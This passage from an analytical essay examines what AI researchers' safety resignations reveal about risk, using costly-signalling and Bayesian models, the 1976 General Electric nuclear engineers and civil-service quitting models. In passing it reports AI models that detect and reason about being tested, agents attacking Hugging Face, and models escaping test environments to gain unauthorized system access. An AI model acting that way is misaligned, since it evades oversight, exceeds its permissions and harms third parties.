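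Influence also behaves differently from money in the model of refusing, which left it out. A researcher who sees no danger has little use for the power to make a project safer, while one who expects disaster values it highly. Suppose that staying would let the researcher prevent harm worth *i* if the danger is real. Staying is then worth *pi* − *pd*, and the researcher refuses only if

*p*(*d* + *v* − *i*) > *c*

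With the same numbers as before, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent if *i* is 5. If *i* is 10 or more, no probability of disaster is high enough to justify refusing, because the more worried researchers are, the more reason they have to stay and use their influence. Losing influence can therefore deter the most worried researchers from refusing, whereas losing money mainly deters those who are not very worried.

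When an influential person does refuse, an outsider can explain it in two ways. The person may think the danger is very high, or may have concluded that their influence was worth less than it seemed, which lowers *i*. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to products at the company. That sounds more like a fall in *i* than a new discovery about the technology, although it is also evidence about how the company handles danger.

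### Four kinds of costly signal

These losses also differ in when they fall and in whether the person can escape them later. Political scientists studying threats between states had long worked with two kinds of costly signal, which James Fearon set out in 1997. A state can sink costs, by spending money it cannot get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that sunk costs fall immediately, whatever the sender does next, while the costs of tied hands fall later and only if the sender backs down. Separating the timing of a cost from whether it depends on the sender's later actions gives four combinations, two of which the literature had neglected. Quek called these two instalment costs and reducible costs.

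A researcher who quits forfeits any unvested shares, which is close to a pure sunk cost. The shares are gone by the time the public hears the news, and the researcher cannot get them back by recanting or campaigning harder.

Forgone salary is an instalment cost, a future cost that the sender bears whether or not anyone responds to the signal. In Quek's military example, building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. Observers may discount instalments because they are distant and because the sender may stop paying them. A researcher who leaves a $700,000 job for one paying $200,000 gives up $500,000 a year. If observers expect this to last four years, they may count $2 million, but if they expect the researcher to return to industry after six months, they should count $250,000.

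A public vow not to return ties the researcher's hands because breaking it would bring embarrassment or worse, though it carries no penalty while the researcher keeps it. The vow holds only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain from going back. If going back would be worth $2 million and the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $500,000, the vow will not hold. It also adds nothing if no AI company would hire the person again. Quek notes that instalment costs may need tied hands to support them when the sender could stop incurring them. A vow can support forgone salary in this way by making an early return less likely.

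Quek calls a cost reducible if the sender has already incurred it and can offset it by carrying out the threat or promise. His example is packing one's bags after a quarrel, which makes a threat to leave more believable because the effort is useful only if one moves out. For an AI researcher who threatens to resign if the company releases a certain model, the equivalent might be a deposit on a flat in another city, which is wasted if the researcher stays. The loss of a job that can be resumed is not reducible in this sense, because the researcher reduces it by going back rather than by carrying out the threat.

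If a researcher can return to her job, backing out of the refusal stops the loss. Quek mentions such an inverse form in passing and observes that it reduces credibility. A researcher on unpaid leave from a $480,000 job loses $40,000 in the first month and can end the loss by coming back on Monday. But the option to return does have one advantage for outsiders. If she is still away after a year, they know that she has turned down the job every month and given up $480,000.

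Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened war over a piece of territory unless country Z withdrew, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. The wording was adapted to one kind of cost. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings appear below, beside the nearest equivalent of each kind of cost for an AI researcher.

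| Kind of cost | Nearest equivalent | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Forfeiting unvested shares | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | Forgone salary | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Public vow not to return | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | Preparing in advance to leave | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat no more credible than a free one, except when the cost was reducible. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, because observers notice that the sender could have accepted a higher cost. They may react the same way to a millionaire who publicly gives up a month's salary. High costs made the threat more credible in three of the four experiments. With instalments, the gain over a free threat was too small to distinguish from chance, as one would expect if people discount future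 losses.

Comparisons between the rows are less reliable. Ratings in the no-cost column ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap of 1.34, while raising a sunk cost from nothing to the maximum added only 0.85, so the wording of the descriptions evidently mattered a good deal. The participants were also judging whether a country would carry out its threat. For a researcher, the equivalent is whether she will stay away, which bears more on her sincerity than on her accuracy. The participants also knew the exact cost, whereas almost nobody knows exactly what an AI researcher gives up by resigning.

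### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had researched how to train AI models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), though Nolan dates the post a day earlier. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and surpass people, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught up in a race to get there first.

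He explained the decision to Mills in an interview the next day. He said AI systems were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, and gave the example of models that detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. This, together with the pressure to win, was his breaking point. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also described an atmosphere in which fear of OpenAI and China, which he considered excessive, could help justify pressing on.

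The admission about Anthropic limits what we can infer from his warning, since he was not reporting misconduct he had witnessed there. It is also some evidence that he was sincere. Someone willing to say anything to hurt the company could have claimed that it broke its safety rules, and outsiders could not easily have checked.

Coxon says Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest. He left after four, so he took none. Nobody has published the size of his grant. At the rate implied by Ho's holding, six months would bring about $525,000, but the two men worked for different companies, probably on different terms, so this gives only a sense of scale. Coxon also gave up whatever would have vested later, but outsiders don't know how long he would have stayed. His salary at Anthropic and his later earnings are unknown too.

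The timing of his departure is the most informative part, because he could have waited until November, collected his first shares and then published the same post. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Since he did not wait, something about leaving at once was worth more to him than the shares. He may not have wanted to do the work for another two months, or he may have wanted to speak before Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Nolan reported could come as early as mid-October. He may also have wanted the credibility of owning no Anthropic shares. Any of these motives would fit a sincere warning. But someone who sincerely expected disaster towards the end of the decade could also have waited two months, so his early departure does not show how likely he thought disaster was.

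Coxon himself drew attention to the shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. This is true as far as Anthropic's shares go, and it answers the suspicion that he was advertising the company for his own profit. But owning no shares isn't a sacrifice in itself, since most people own none. By forfeiting his, Coxon also showed that he was willing to give up money for his independence.

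He still has shares in OpenAI, though his statement covered only Anthropic's valuation. It is hard to tell how the shares affect his interests. Frightening talk could raise their value by making AI companies look powerful and attracting investors, or lower it by bringing regulation or scaring investors away, and he criticised OpenAI by name.

Coxon's OpenAI shares matter more to how large the loss was for him. Suppose the Anthropic shares he gave up were worth $500,000. If he had $100,000 otherwise, staying would have made him six times as rich, a difference of about 1.79 on the logarithmic scale. If his OpenAI shares and savings came to $3 million, staying would have made him only a sixth richer, a difference of about 0.15. On this scale, the sacrifice would be more than eleven times as large in the first case as in the second. The public knows that Coxon passed up money he could have had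 by waiting, but cannot tell whether it was most of his prospective wealth or a modest part of it.

### How the other resignations compare

Six other departures show that outsiders rarely have the figures they need. The table lists what each person is known to have lost or put at risk by leaving, and what remains unknown.

| Person and employer | Left | Stated concern | Known cost | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
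| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI | His post, at the age of 75 | Any unvested shares |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | About $1.7 million of vested shares put at risk, later kept | Unvested shares, change in salary |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | November 2024, announced January 2025 | The pace of AI and the race between companies | His post after four years | Shares, change in salary |
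| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril"; no specific reason for leaving | His post as head of a research team | Shares, change in salary |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT and the manipulation of users | Her post after two years | Shares, change in salary |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | A race to build superhuman AI | All his Anthropic shares, two months before any vested | Value of those shares and of his OpenAI shares, change in salary |
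| David Robinson, OpenAI | By early October 2026 | A "broken" culture | His post leading the writing of safety reports | Shares, change in salary |

Hinton probably gave up the least in proportion to what he had. Google had paid $44 million in 2013 for a small company he had founded with two of his students, and he said his age was one reason for retiring. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. He left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. Like Coxon, he was warning about where the technology was heading and had no misconduct by his latest employer to report. His knowledge of the field gave people good reason to take his warning seriously, but they could not infer much from his financial sacrifice.

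Kokotajlo was far less famous than Hinton, and the sum was a small fraction of what Google had paid for Hinton's company, yet he risked most of what his family owned. His complaint was also partly about things he had seen. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and was not ready for the consequences. He described a chilling effect on employees who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. His forecast is hard to check, but other employees could confirm or dispute his account of publishing.

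Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. He announced his departure about two months after he left, writing that the pace of AI development terrified him and that the race towards general AI was a very risky gamble. At a typical technology company, much of an employee's first share grant vests within four years, so he may have kept a good deal of equity. This is a guess from common practice, and he may equally have forfeited newer grants.

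In his letter, as quoted by Entrepreneur, Sharma came closest to complaining about Anthropic when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Readers could take this as criticism of the company, a remark about people in general, or an account of his own struggles. Even if he had published the exact value of the shares he left behind, readers would not have known which belief the sacrifice was supposed to support.

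Hitzig left no such doubt. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, she resigned the same week in a guest essay for the *New York Times* that accused OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistakes. The radio station KFGO reported that she objected to ChatGPT's new advertising strategy and its potential for manipulating users. Outsiders can judge the advertisements for themselves, so her argument depends less on what she gave up. Her resignation is evidence about that commercial decision. It would be a mistake to count it as further support for the view that AI may kill everyone, although news reports placed it beside Sharma's letter.

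Robinson's departure is interesting despite the missing figures because he was in charge of writing OpenAI's safety reports. He could see what went into them and what was left out, and by leaving he gave up whatever control he had over their contents. He called OpenAI's culture "broken"; the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders don't know how much he still valued the job by then. If he had stopped believing that the reports affected the company's decisions, he may have thought he was giving up very little influence.

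An "unknown" in the table could be anything from zero to a large sum. Anyone who leaves could clear up much of the uncertainty without revealing detailed finances by stating what percentage of their wealth they forfeited and whether their next job paid less. Of the seven, Kokotajlo came closest to doing this when he said his shares were about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

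## What a refusal reveals about the person and the risk

An outsider who knew the exact value of everything Coxon gave up still could not work out how likely he thought a disaster was, because the refusal threshold, *c*/(*d* + *v*), also depends on how heavily taking part would weigh on a person's conscience (*d*) and how much good they expect a warning to do (*v*).

Suppose four researchers resign on the same day, and their resignations look alike from outside. The first would lose two years' salary and has ordinary scruples, so *d* + *v* is 10 and her threshold is 20 percent. The second would lose as much but is tormented by the thought of contributing to a catastrophe, so *d* + *v* is 40 and his threshold is 5 percent. The third has ordinary scruples but is so rich that the loss matters only a tenth as much to her, so her threshold is 2 percent. The fourth is like the first but ambitious,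 and he expects the fame of resigning to be worth a year and a half's salary, which lowers his threshold to 5 percent.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several different causes would produce the same observation. Outsiders have to learn something about the person to solve it, because more detail about the resignation does not help.

Knowing something about the refuser can greatly change what an outsider should infer from a refusal. Suppose four insiders in five refuse when they put the chance of disaster above 20 percent, and the fifth refuses when it is above 5 percent. Anyone who sees alarming evidence puts the chance at 30 percent, and anyone who sees reassuring evidence puts it at 8 percent. An outsider who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the evidence is alarming should raise that to 56 percent on hearing that a randomly chosen insider has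 refused. If the outsider then learns that this insider is one of the scrupulous minority, the estimate falls back to 20 percent, because such a person would have refused either way. If the insider belongs to the majority, the evidence is certainly alarming. Real people don't divide so neatly, but an outsider can learn more from a little knowledge of the refuser's character than from the size of the grant they gave up.

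### Facts, judgement and conscience

An outsider would most like to know whether an expert who refuses has seen something secret, interprets public information better than other people do, or simply objects to the work more than most.

Someone with undisclosed facts can usually name an event and give a date, system or document that others could check. If the check succeeds, the person's sacrifice adds little further evidence. The sacrifice is most useful as evidence when a confidentiality agreement stops the person from publishing, though a private report to a regulator would be more useful. Someone who refuses and is free to name such events, but names none, probably doesn't know of any. Neither Coxon nor Benton named a failure that wasn't already public, so their resignations are poor evidence of a hidden one.

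Benton did add a judgement to the public facts. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone can read about both companies' incidents, but judging whether luck or care prevented a worse one at Anthropic takes experience of how the company works. Outsiders can test such a judgement by asking whether people with the same training but different values agree. If engineers who admire a technology share the doubts of a colleague who dislikes it, and some of them leave as well, that colleague's dislike cannot explain the doubts. A record of earlier forecasts also helps, where one exists.

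If a person would still refuse to take part after the danger shrank, the refusal reflects an unusual aversion to taking part. The simplest test is to ask what finding would bring them back. An engineer who would return once the company strengthened a wall is objecting to a risk. A pacifist who would not design missiles under any circumstances may be admirable and well informed, but her refusal is no reason to think the missiles are likely to explode on the launch pad.

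Most refusers have more than one of these reasons and give them all together.

### The General Electric engineers

On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Time described them as middle managers in well-paid jobs. Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation, Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Minor was responsible for designing many safety and control systems. They left to campaign full time for a measure on California's June ballot that would curb new reactors. Nobody published their salaries, but they gave up that income and presumably any future with a reactor manufacturer.

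In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) mixed judgement, values and a few facts. "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage" is a judgement. His objection to using nuclear power for thirty years and leaving waste that would endanger thousands of generations is mostly about values. For facts, he recalled his wife's shock at finding a container for the family's urine samples on the doorstep at Hanford, a government plutonium site, and he accused the industry of whitewashing its problems, but he named no reactor, component or accident.

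The three engineers were far more specific before Congress, in hearings that ran from February 18 to March 4 and were published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976). General Electric's managers answered them point by point on March 25 before a working group of the government's expert committee on reactor safeguards, in a meeting transcribed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976). By the managers' account, the engineers had warned that operators of a running plant could not detect cracks in the spargers, which spread returning water inside the reactor. The engineers had also said that drilling used fuel to fix a vibration problem would be dangerous, that control rods could lose the boron that lets them stop the reaction, and that parts of the mechanism driving the rods were cracking.

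The Commission's chairman, William Anders, had asked the committee whether the three raised safety issues it did not know about, and whether they presented new information that called for action. Those questions would suit almost any expert refusal. Gail Ross, who managed licensing for General Electric, told the working group that exhaustive efforts to discredit the industry had not produced "a single new issue". His employer had an obvious interest in that answer, but *Time* had also reported that the three offered no new arguments at their press conference. Specialists seem to have learned few undisclosed facts from them.

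Their judgement is harder to dismiss. Ron Engel, another General Electric manager, accepted several of the facts but disputed their importance. The company had inspected twenty plants and found cracked spargers in six. Engel agreed that operators could not detect the cracks while a plant was running, but said a serious failure would show up as uneven power. He also accepted that the rod mechanisms had cracked, but said that in tests they had kept working for up to six times their expected life.

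Ross treated the lack of new issues as evidence that the licensing system worked, but regulators can know about a danger for years without removing it. When Congress asked whether plants should cut back once they had too many unresolved safety issues, the committee replied in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that the type of issue mattered more than the number. What counts as private information also depends on the audience. The committee had heard most of the information before, but it was probably new to Californians deciding how to vote in June.

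Later events supported part of the warning. In 1975 Bridenbaugh assessed General Electric's Mark 1 design and had very little confidence that it could contain the pressure of a meltdown, according to Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted*. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three cores melted and radioactive material escaped. The plant had five Mark 1 reactors, according to Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011).

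Bridenbaugh's general doubt about the containment therefore held up well, though the details match Fukushima less closely. General Electric's reviewer described the 1976 containment testimony as dealing with dynamic loads, meaning sudden forces on the structure, whereas at Fukushima heat and pressure built up over hours and days. Other warnings were less accurate. Minor feared that the growth of nuclear power would quickly use up the world's uranium and force a switch to plutonium, but half a century later this had not happened.

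Hindsight also simplified the engineers' reasons. After Fukushima, NBC Bay Area reported that the three had quit because the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake. But in 1976 Minor had written about waste, sabotage and weapons. *Time* reported that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shaken him, and that all three disliked American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa. People tend to remember refusers for the warning that came true. Judging how well a refusal predicted trouble requires checking what the person said at the time and also counting the warnings that did not come true.

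### Rival motives

Critics of the three engineers concentrated on their motives. They belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and one former member described its followers as having "a fervor about changing the world for the better". According to *Time*'s *The San Jose Three*, they had decided in December to resign, then waited and planned the announcement with James Burch, a fellow member who led a campaign for the ballot measure. *Time* was not neutral, and ended the article by calling nuclear power one of the country's best hopes for energy, but it also wrote that no one doubted the men's sincerity.

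A suspicious detail counts against a refuser only if it is less common among people who are really worried than among those who are not. Careful timing is weak evidence against a refuser, because an engineer who sincerely wants to influence a vote will also choose the moment with care. If nine in ten publicity seekers and eight in ten sincere campaigners would plan such an announcement, learning that it was planned multiplies the odds that the refuser is seeking publicity by only about 1.1.

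How refusers behave when they can expect little attention is better evidence of whether they want publicity than the size of their audience, which shows little about motive. Testimony about boron loss and cracked spargers is unlikely to bring fame, and Bridenbaugh was still discussing the Mark 1 in public 35 years later. Someone who makes bigger claims each time interest fades, without citing anything new, is more likely to be seeking publicity. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, but he could hardly have counted on that.

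*Ideology* is the hardest motive to rule out in the engineers' case. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes might have "sensitized" him and the others to the hazards of nuclear plants. The group may have taught them to see dangers that were not there, or to notice real ones they had been ignoring. If their technical doubts had clearly come first, ideology would explain less. Minor wrote that radioactivity had worried him since his earliest days at Hanford, but he went on designing control systems for years, so something later must have led him to stop.

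Because the three had the same values, their agreement cannot settle the matter. A fourth engineer, Pollard, resigned from the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at about the same time and testified to the same congressional committee. He is closer to the kind of witness outsiders need, because he worked for the regulator and *Time* did not count him among the foundation's members.

Exhaustion alone is weak evidence that someone resigned because of *burnout*, since worrying about a danger is also exhausting. Burnout is a more likely explanation if the person had earlier asked for leave or a transfer, if they rested for several months afterwards, or if many people also left equally overworked teams whose work is harmless. It is less likely if the person went straight into demanding work on the same danger. The engineers did this, according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*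 for Bridenbaugh, though that group had campaigned alongside him.

To judge whether a refusal stems from a *grievance*, outsiders need to know when events happened. A missed promotion that came before the first complaint about safety suggests resentment, while one that came afterwards may have been a punishment for complaining. General Electric said the engineers had never mentioned "any broad concern" to management, but the engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts, a dispute that a dated memo would have settled. People with a grudge also tend to criticise one employer, whereas Minor condemned a whole industry, and Coxon criticised OpenAI, in which he still held shares, as well as Anthropic.

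When a refuser leaves for a competing venture, it matters whether the venture does the same dangerous work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and founded a company that builds the same kind of system. Their departure fits a belief that they could build it more carefully, but is hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody should build it. A refuser who joins a watchdog or a campaign also gains if the public becomes alarmed, but worried people would seek out such jobs anyway. How much the job pays reveals more, as does whether the person accepted it before or after first raising the concern.

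These motives are irrelevant to any claim that other people can check. For example, six plants had cracked spargers regardless of what the engineers had discussed in their classes.

### When the most worried stay

When a researcher's influence inside a company (*i*) is worth more than *d* + *v*, greater worry makes refusing less attractive, so a resignation can be reassuring. Suppose the head of a safety team has *i* at 14 and *d* + *v* at 10, would lose 2 by leaving, and has an outside offer that brings a private gain of 3. She leaves if 3 − 4*p* is more than 2, that is, if she puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent. At 10 percent she takes the offer, and at 40 percent she stays. An outsider who took her departure as a sign of alarm would be mistaken. Nobody knows how many such people exist, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about reading a refusal as a warning when the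 refuser had real power and moved somewhere attractive.

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, studied a similar choice among American civil servants. In their model, policies are points on a line, with the status quo at zero and the two parties' presidents on either side. An official and the president each put effort into drafting a workable policy, and more effort makes success more likely. The president then chooses a policy, and the official must either carry it out or quit. After an election, the same steps repeat once, possibly under a different president.

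The official cannot sabotage the policy, which goes ahead even if she quits. Her only gain from quitting is "clean hands", the model's term for the relief of not personally carrying out something she detests. She gives up any say over policy after the election. Clean hands correspond to *d* in the refusal model, and the say over later policy corresponds to *i*.

Many moderates quit, while the officials most strongly opposed to the president often stay because they hope to shape policy under a friendlier successor. Very moderate officials on the president's own side may also stay under an extreme president if they think they can soften later policies.

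For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance of a friendlier president. Shaping the next policy would be worth 10 to an extreme official and 4 to a moderate one. Carrying out the present policy makes the extreme official worse off by 4 and the moderate by 3. The extreme official's chance to shape policy is worth 5, more than the 4 she loses by staying, so she stays. The moderate's chance is worth only 2, less than the 3 he loses, so he quits. As power changes hands between the parties, the agency loses its committed moderates and keeps its committed extremists, along with moderate "slackers", who care about their wages and put little effort into policy.

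In this model, the people who resign come from nearer the middle of the range of alarm, though outsiders often assume they are the most alarmed. An AI company could show the same pattern if its most frightened researchers most want to be present when the important decisions are made. But waiting makes less sense at an AI company. A president faces an election after four years, while the head of an AI company may stay indefinitely, so a researcher who waits can only hope for a new law or a change of heart. The model also deals with preferences rather than beliefs about danger, and it has no outside audience. An official who quits reveals that she dislikes a policy, but no hidden fact about it.

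The evidence on civil servants only partly fits a theory in which the strongest opponents tend to wait. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite research that found departures rose after a change of party, particularly at the highest levels and among officials whose views differed most from the new president's.

The influence people have by staying depends partly on how easily they could leave. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) mathematically modelled the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that discontented members of an organisation can either leave or speak up. In his model, leaders and members divide a benefit worth 1, which both lose if the members leave. Unorganised members get only what leaving would be worth to them. If they organise, they can bargain for half of whatever both sides gain by staying together.

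Suppose leaving would be worth 0.3 to the staff and would leave the company's leaders with 0.2. Staying together then creates an extra 0.5. Organised staff get half of that, which raises their total from 0.3 to 0.55, so organising is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 0.25. If better jobs elsewhere raise the value of leaving to 0.5, organised staff get 0.65, but the gain from organising drops to 0.15 because they would get 0.5 anyway. Better outside jobs therefore make staff less likely to organise, even though they strengthen the position of staff who do.

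Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model, because the leaders know exactly what everyone wants and concede just enough to keep them. When someone resigns from a real company, the leaders may have misjudged that person or decided that the company could manage without them.

### The argument over leaving

Insiders' views on whether to resign affect what outsiders can infer from a resignation, because those views help determine who leaves. The economist Alex Tabarrok took up the question in January 2026, after at least six federal prosecutors had resigned, objecting to pressure to investigate the widow of a woman killed by an immigration agent, rather than the agent. In Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?*, he accepted that a resignation can work as a signal, since someone who gives up a lot must think the issue is important. It can also create common knowledge, where people know about a problem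 and know that everyone else does too.

But he added that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection", because good people leave the institution to the bad ones and it gets worse. Suppose five members of a ten-person safety team would stand up to a reckless manager. If three of them resign, only two of the remaining seven would stand up to the manager.

Tabarrok thought that prosecutors who stayed could demand written orders, document what happened and alert an inspector general. He also warned that people who stay can get used to a series of small compromises even if they would refuse one great betrayal, and he suggested deciding in advance which lines not to cross. On balance he favoured staying. When Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, a resignation could call others to action, but Tabarrok doubted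 that anyone would respond to one now. In the refusal model's terms, he thought *v* had fallen while *i* was still worth having. His case for staying is weaker at a private AI company, which has no inspector general.

In October 2026, Bengio reached the opposite conclusion about AI companies. He thinks *i* is small, arguing that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not condemn people who stayed.

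He also gave insiders a reason to distrust their own estimates of it. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He now calls this motivated reasoning. People who love their jobs are tempted to overestimate the good they do by staying. Those who have left are tempted to exaggerate the danger that justified leaving, so what a refuser said before leaving is usually better evidence than what they say afterward.

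Bengio was recruiting as well as advising. He had founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He thought it lacked time and people. By Gehlbach's reasoning, such an offer might help even the employees who turn it down, because a company has to concede more to staff who could easily leave.

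Several people had explained or defended staying before Bengio wrote. Benton described former colleagues as caught between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which might involve them in enormous harm. Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models became lucrative. That history makes it harder to dismiss Hubinger's estimate of the risk as advertising. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He had led a team studying the stakes of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

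Public support from colleagues who stayed, which Nolan considered new in Coxon's case, helps with the identification problem. If Hubinger and Coxon both think the danger is serious, but one stays and the other leaves, an unusually high *p* probably doesn't explain the departure. They may differ over conscience, money or how much an insider can achieve. Outsiders can look for evidence of insiders' influence, such as releases that safety staff delayed or changed. The evidence so far is mixed. Employees once forced OpenAI's president to back down, but its Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised.

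Bengio's appeal may also change how much outsiders can learn from later resignations. In the earlier example, 3 percent of alarmed insiders and 0.3 percent of reassured ones refuse, and one refusal raises belief from 20 to 71 percent. If the appeal persuades another 2 percent of each group to refuse, a refusal raises belief to only about 35 percent. If it persuades another 2 percent of the alarmed group only, the figure is about 81 percent. Bengio addressed those who "truly prioritize safety", so the effect is probably in between. Outsiders can get some idea of it by checking whether people who leave after reading his appeal name any danger that he did not.

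## Why an insider's refusal can tell more than lay protest

An AI researcher who resigns over a danger may know more about it than a worried member of the public, because expertise makes the researcher's reading of evidence more accurate and access gives the researcher evidence that the public lacks. Many people have only one of these. An assistant who takes minutes at a company's safety meetings has access but may not understand the test results, while a computer science professor would understand them but has to wait until the company publishes them.

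Employees at an AI company use unreleased models, so they know what the technology can do before outsiders do. They see internal test results, including some that are never published. They also observe model behaviour first-hand, such as the test detection that Coxon described to Mills.

Employees also hear about incidents earlier and in more detail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. While outsiders know what the companies chose to announce, an employee with the right permissions could also read the logs, count the near misses and see how long it took anyone to notice.

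Outsiders probably have the most trouble seeing how a company makes its decisions, including who objected to a release, on what grounds, and whether anyone listened. Junior researchers often don't know this either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet. As head of alignment science, Hubinger is well placed to know whether a plan exists, while someone four months into the job might not be.

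### How much one more reading adds

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's work is dangerous. Each insider sees evidence that is right 80 percent of the time, and the outsider can infer that evidence from the insider's behaviour. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. An insider sees alarming evidence at 160 of the dangerous companies and 160 of the safe ones. Learning that one insider saw alarming evidence therefore raises the outsider's estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

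Suppose a second insider at each of those 320 companies sees different evidence, with errors independent of the first insider's. That evidence is alarming at 128 of the 160 dangerous companies and 32 of the 160 safe ones, so if both insiders see alarming evidence, the probability that their company is dangerous rises to 80 percent.

If the second insider has read only the same internal report as the first, the second insider's evidence is alarming at all 320 companies, and belief stays at 50 percent. Their agreement helps a little because it suggests that the first insider did not misread the report, but it can't show that the report was right. Most pairs of colleagues share some of their evidence but not all of it. If the second insider relies on the first one's report half the time and on separate evidence the other half, two alarming readings raise belief to 60 percent.

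Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and had probably read many of the same documents, so an outsider should not count them as two independent witnesses. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, is a somewhat better second witness because his evidence came from another company, though Coxon had spent most of his career there. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He said he wasn't sure.

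The 50 percent figure also overstates how much a refusal reveals, because outsiders can rarely infer exactly what an insider saw. In an earlier example, 30 percent of insiders with alarming evidence refused, compared with 3 percent of those with reassuring evidence. If the evidence is right 80 percent of the time, one refusal raises the estimated probability of danger from 20 percent to about 42 percent.

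The problem of shared evidence is extreme in lay protest. Suppose a thousand people march because they all read the same news story, and such stories are right about whether a danger exists 60 percent of the time. The story justifies raising belief in the danger from 20 to 27 percent, however many people march. An outsider who has already read it learns nothing more about the danger from the march, but does learn how strongly the marchers care, since each gave up a day to be there.

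### What a leader can learn from turnout

Protesters sometimes have separate evidence, and Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, analyzed what a political leader could learn from them. In her model, citizens each have a little private information about a policy, and protesting is a burden. Everyone would prefer that someone else take on that burden, but some people still have reason to protest because the size of the protest influences the leader.

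In an example with invented numbers, a mayor has to decide whether to close a chemical plant that may be leaking. Three hundred residents hate the plant and will march whatever they have seen. Another thousand have no fixed view, but care enough to march if they have noticed something wrong, such as a smell or dead fish. If the plant is leaking, 60 percent of this group will have noticed something, and if it isn't, 20 percent will think they have. The mayor should therefore expect 900 marchers if there is a leak and 500 if there isn't.

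The 300 committed opponents march in either case, so the mayor learns nothing from their turnout and subtracts them. Lohmann calls such people "extremists" and calls the protesters whose turnout is informative "activist moderates". In her model, the leader changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates exceeds a critical threshold. The mayor, for example, might close the plant if she estimates that more than 400 activist moderates have turned out.

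The mayor can subtract the committed opponents from the crowd only if she knows how many there are. If 300 and 700 are equally likely, a march of 900 could mean 600 worried moderates and a leak, or 200 moderates and no leak, so it should leave her no more worried than before.

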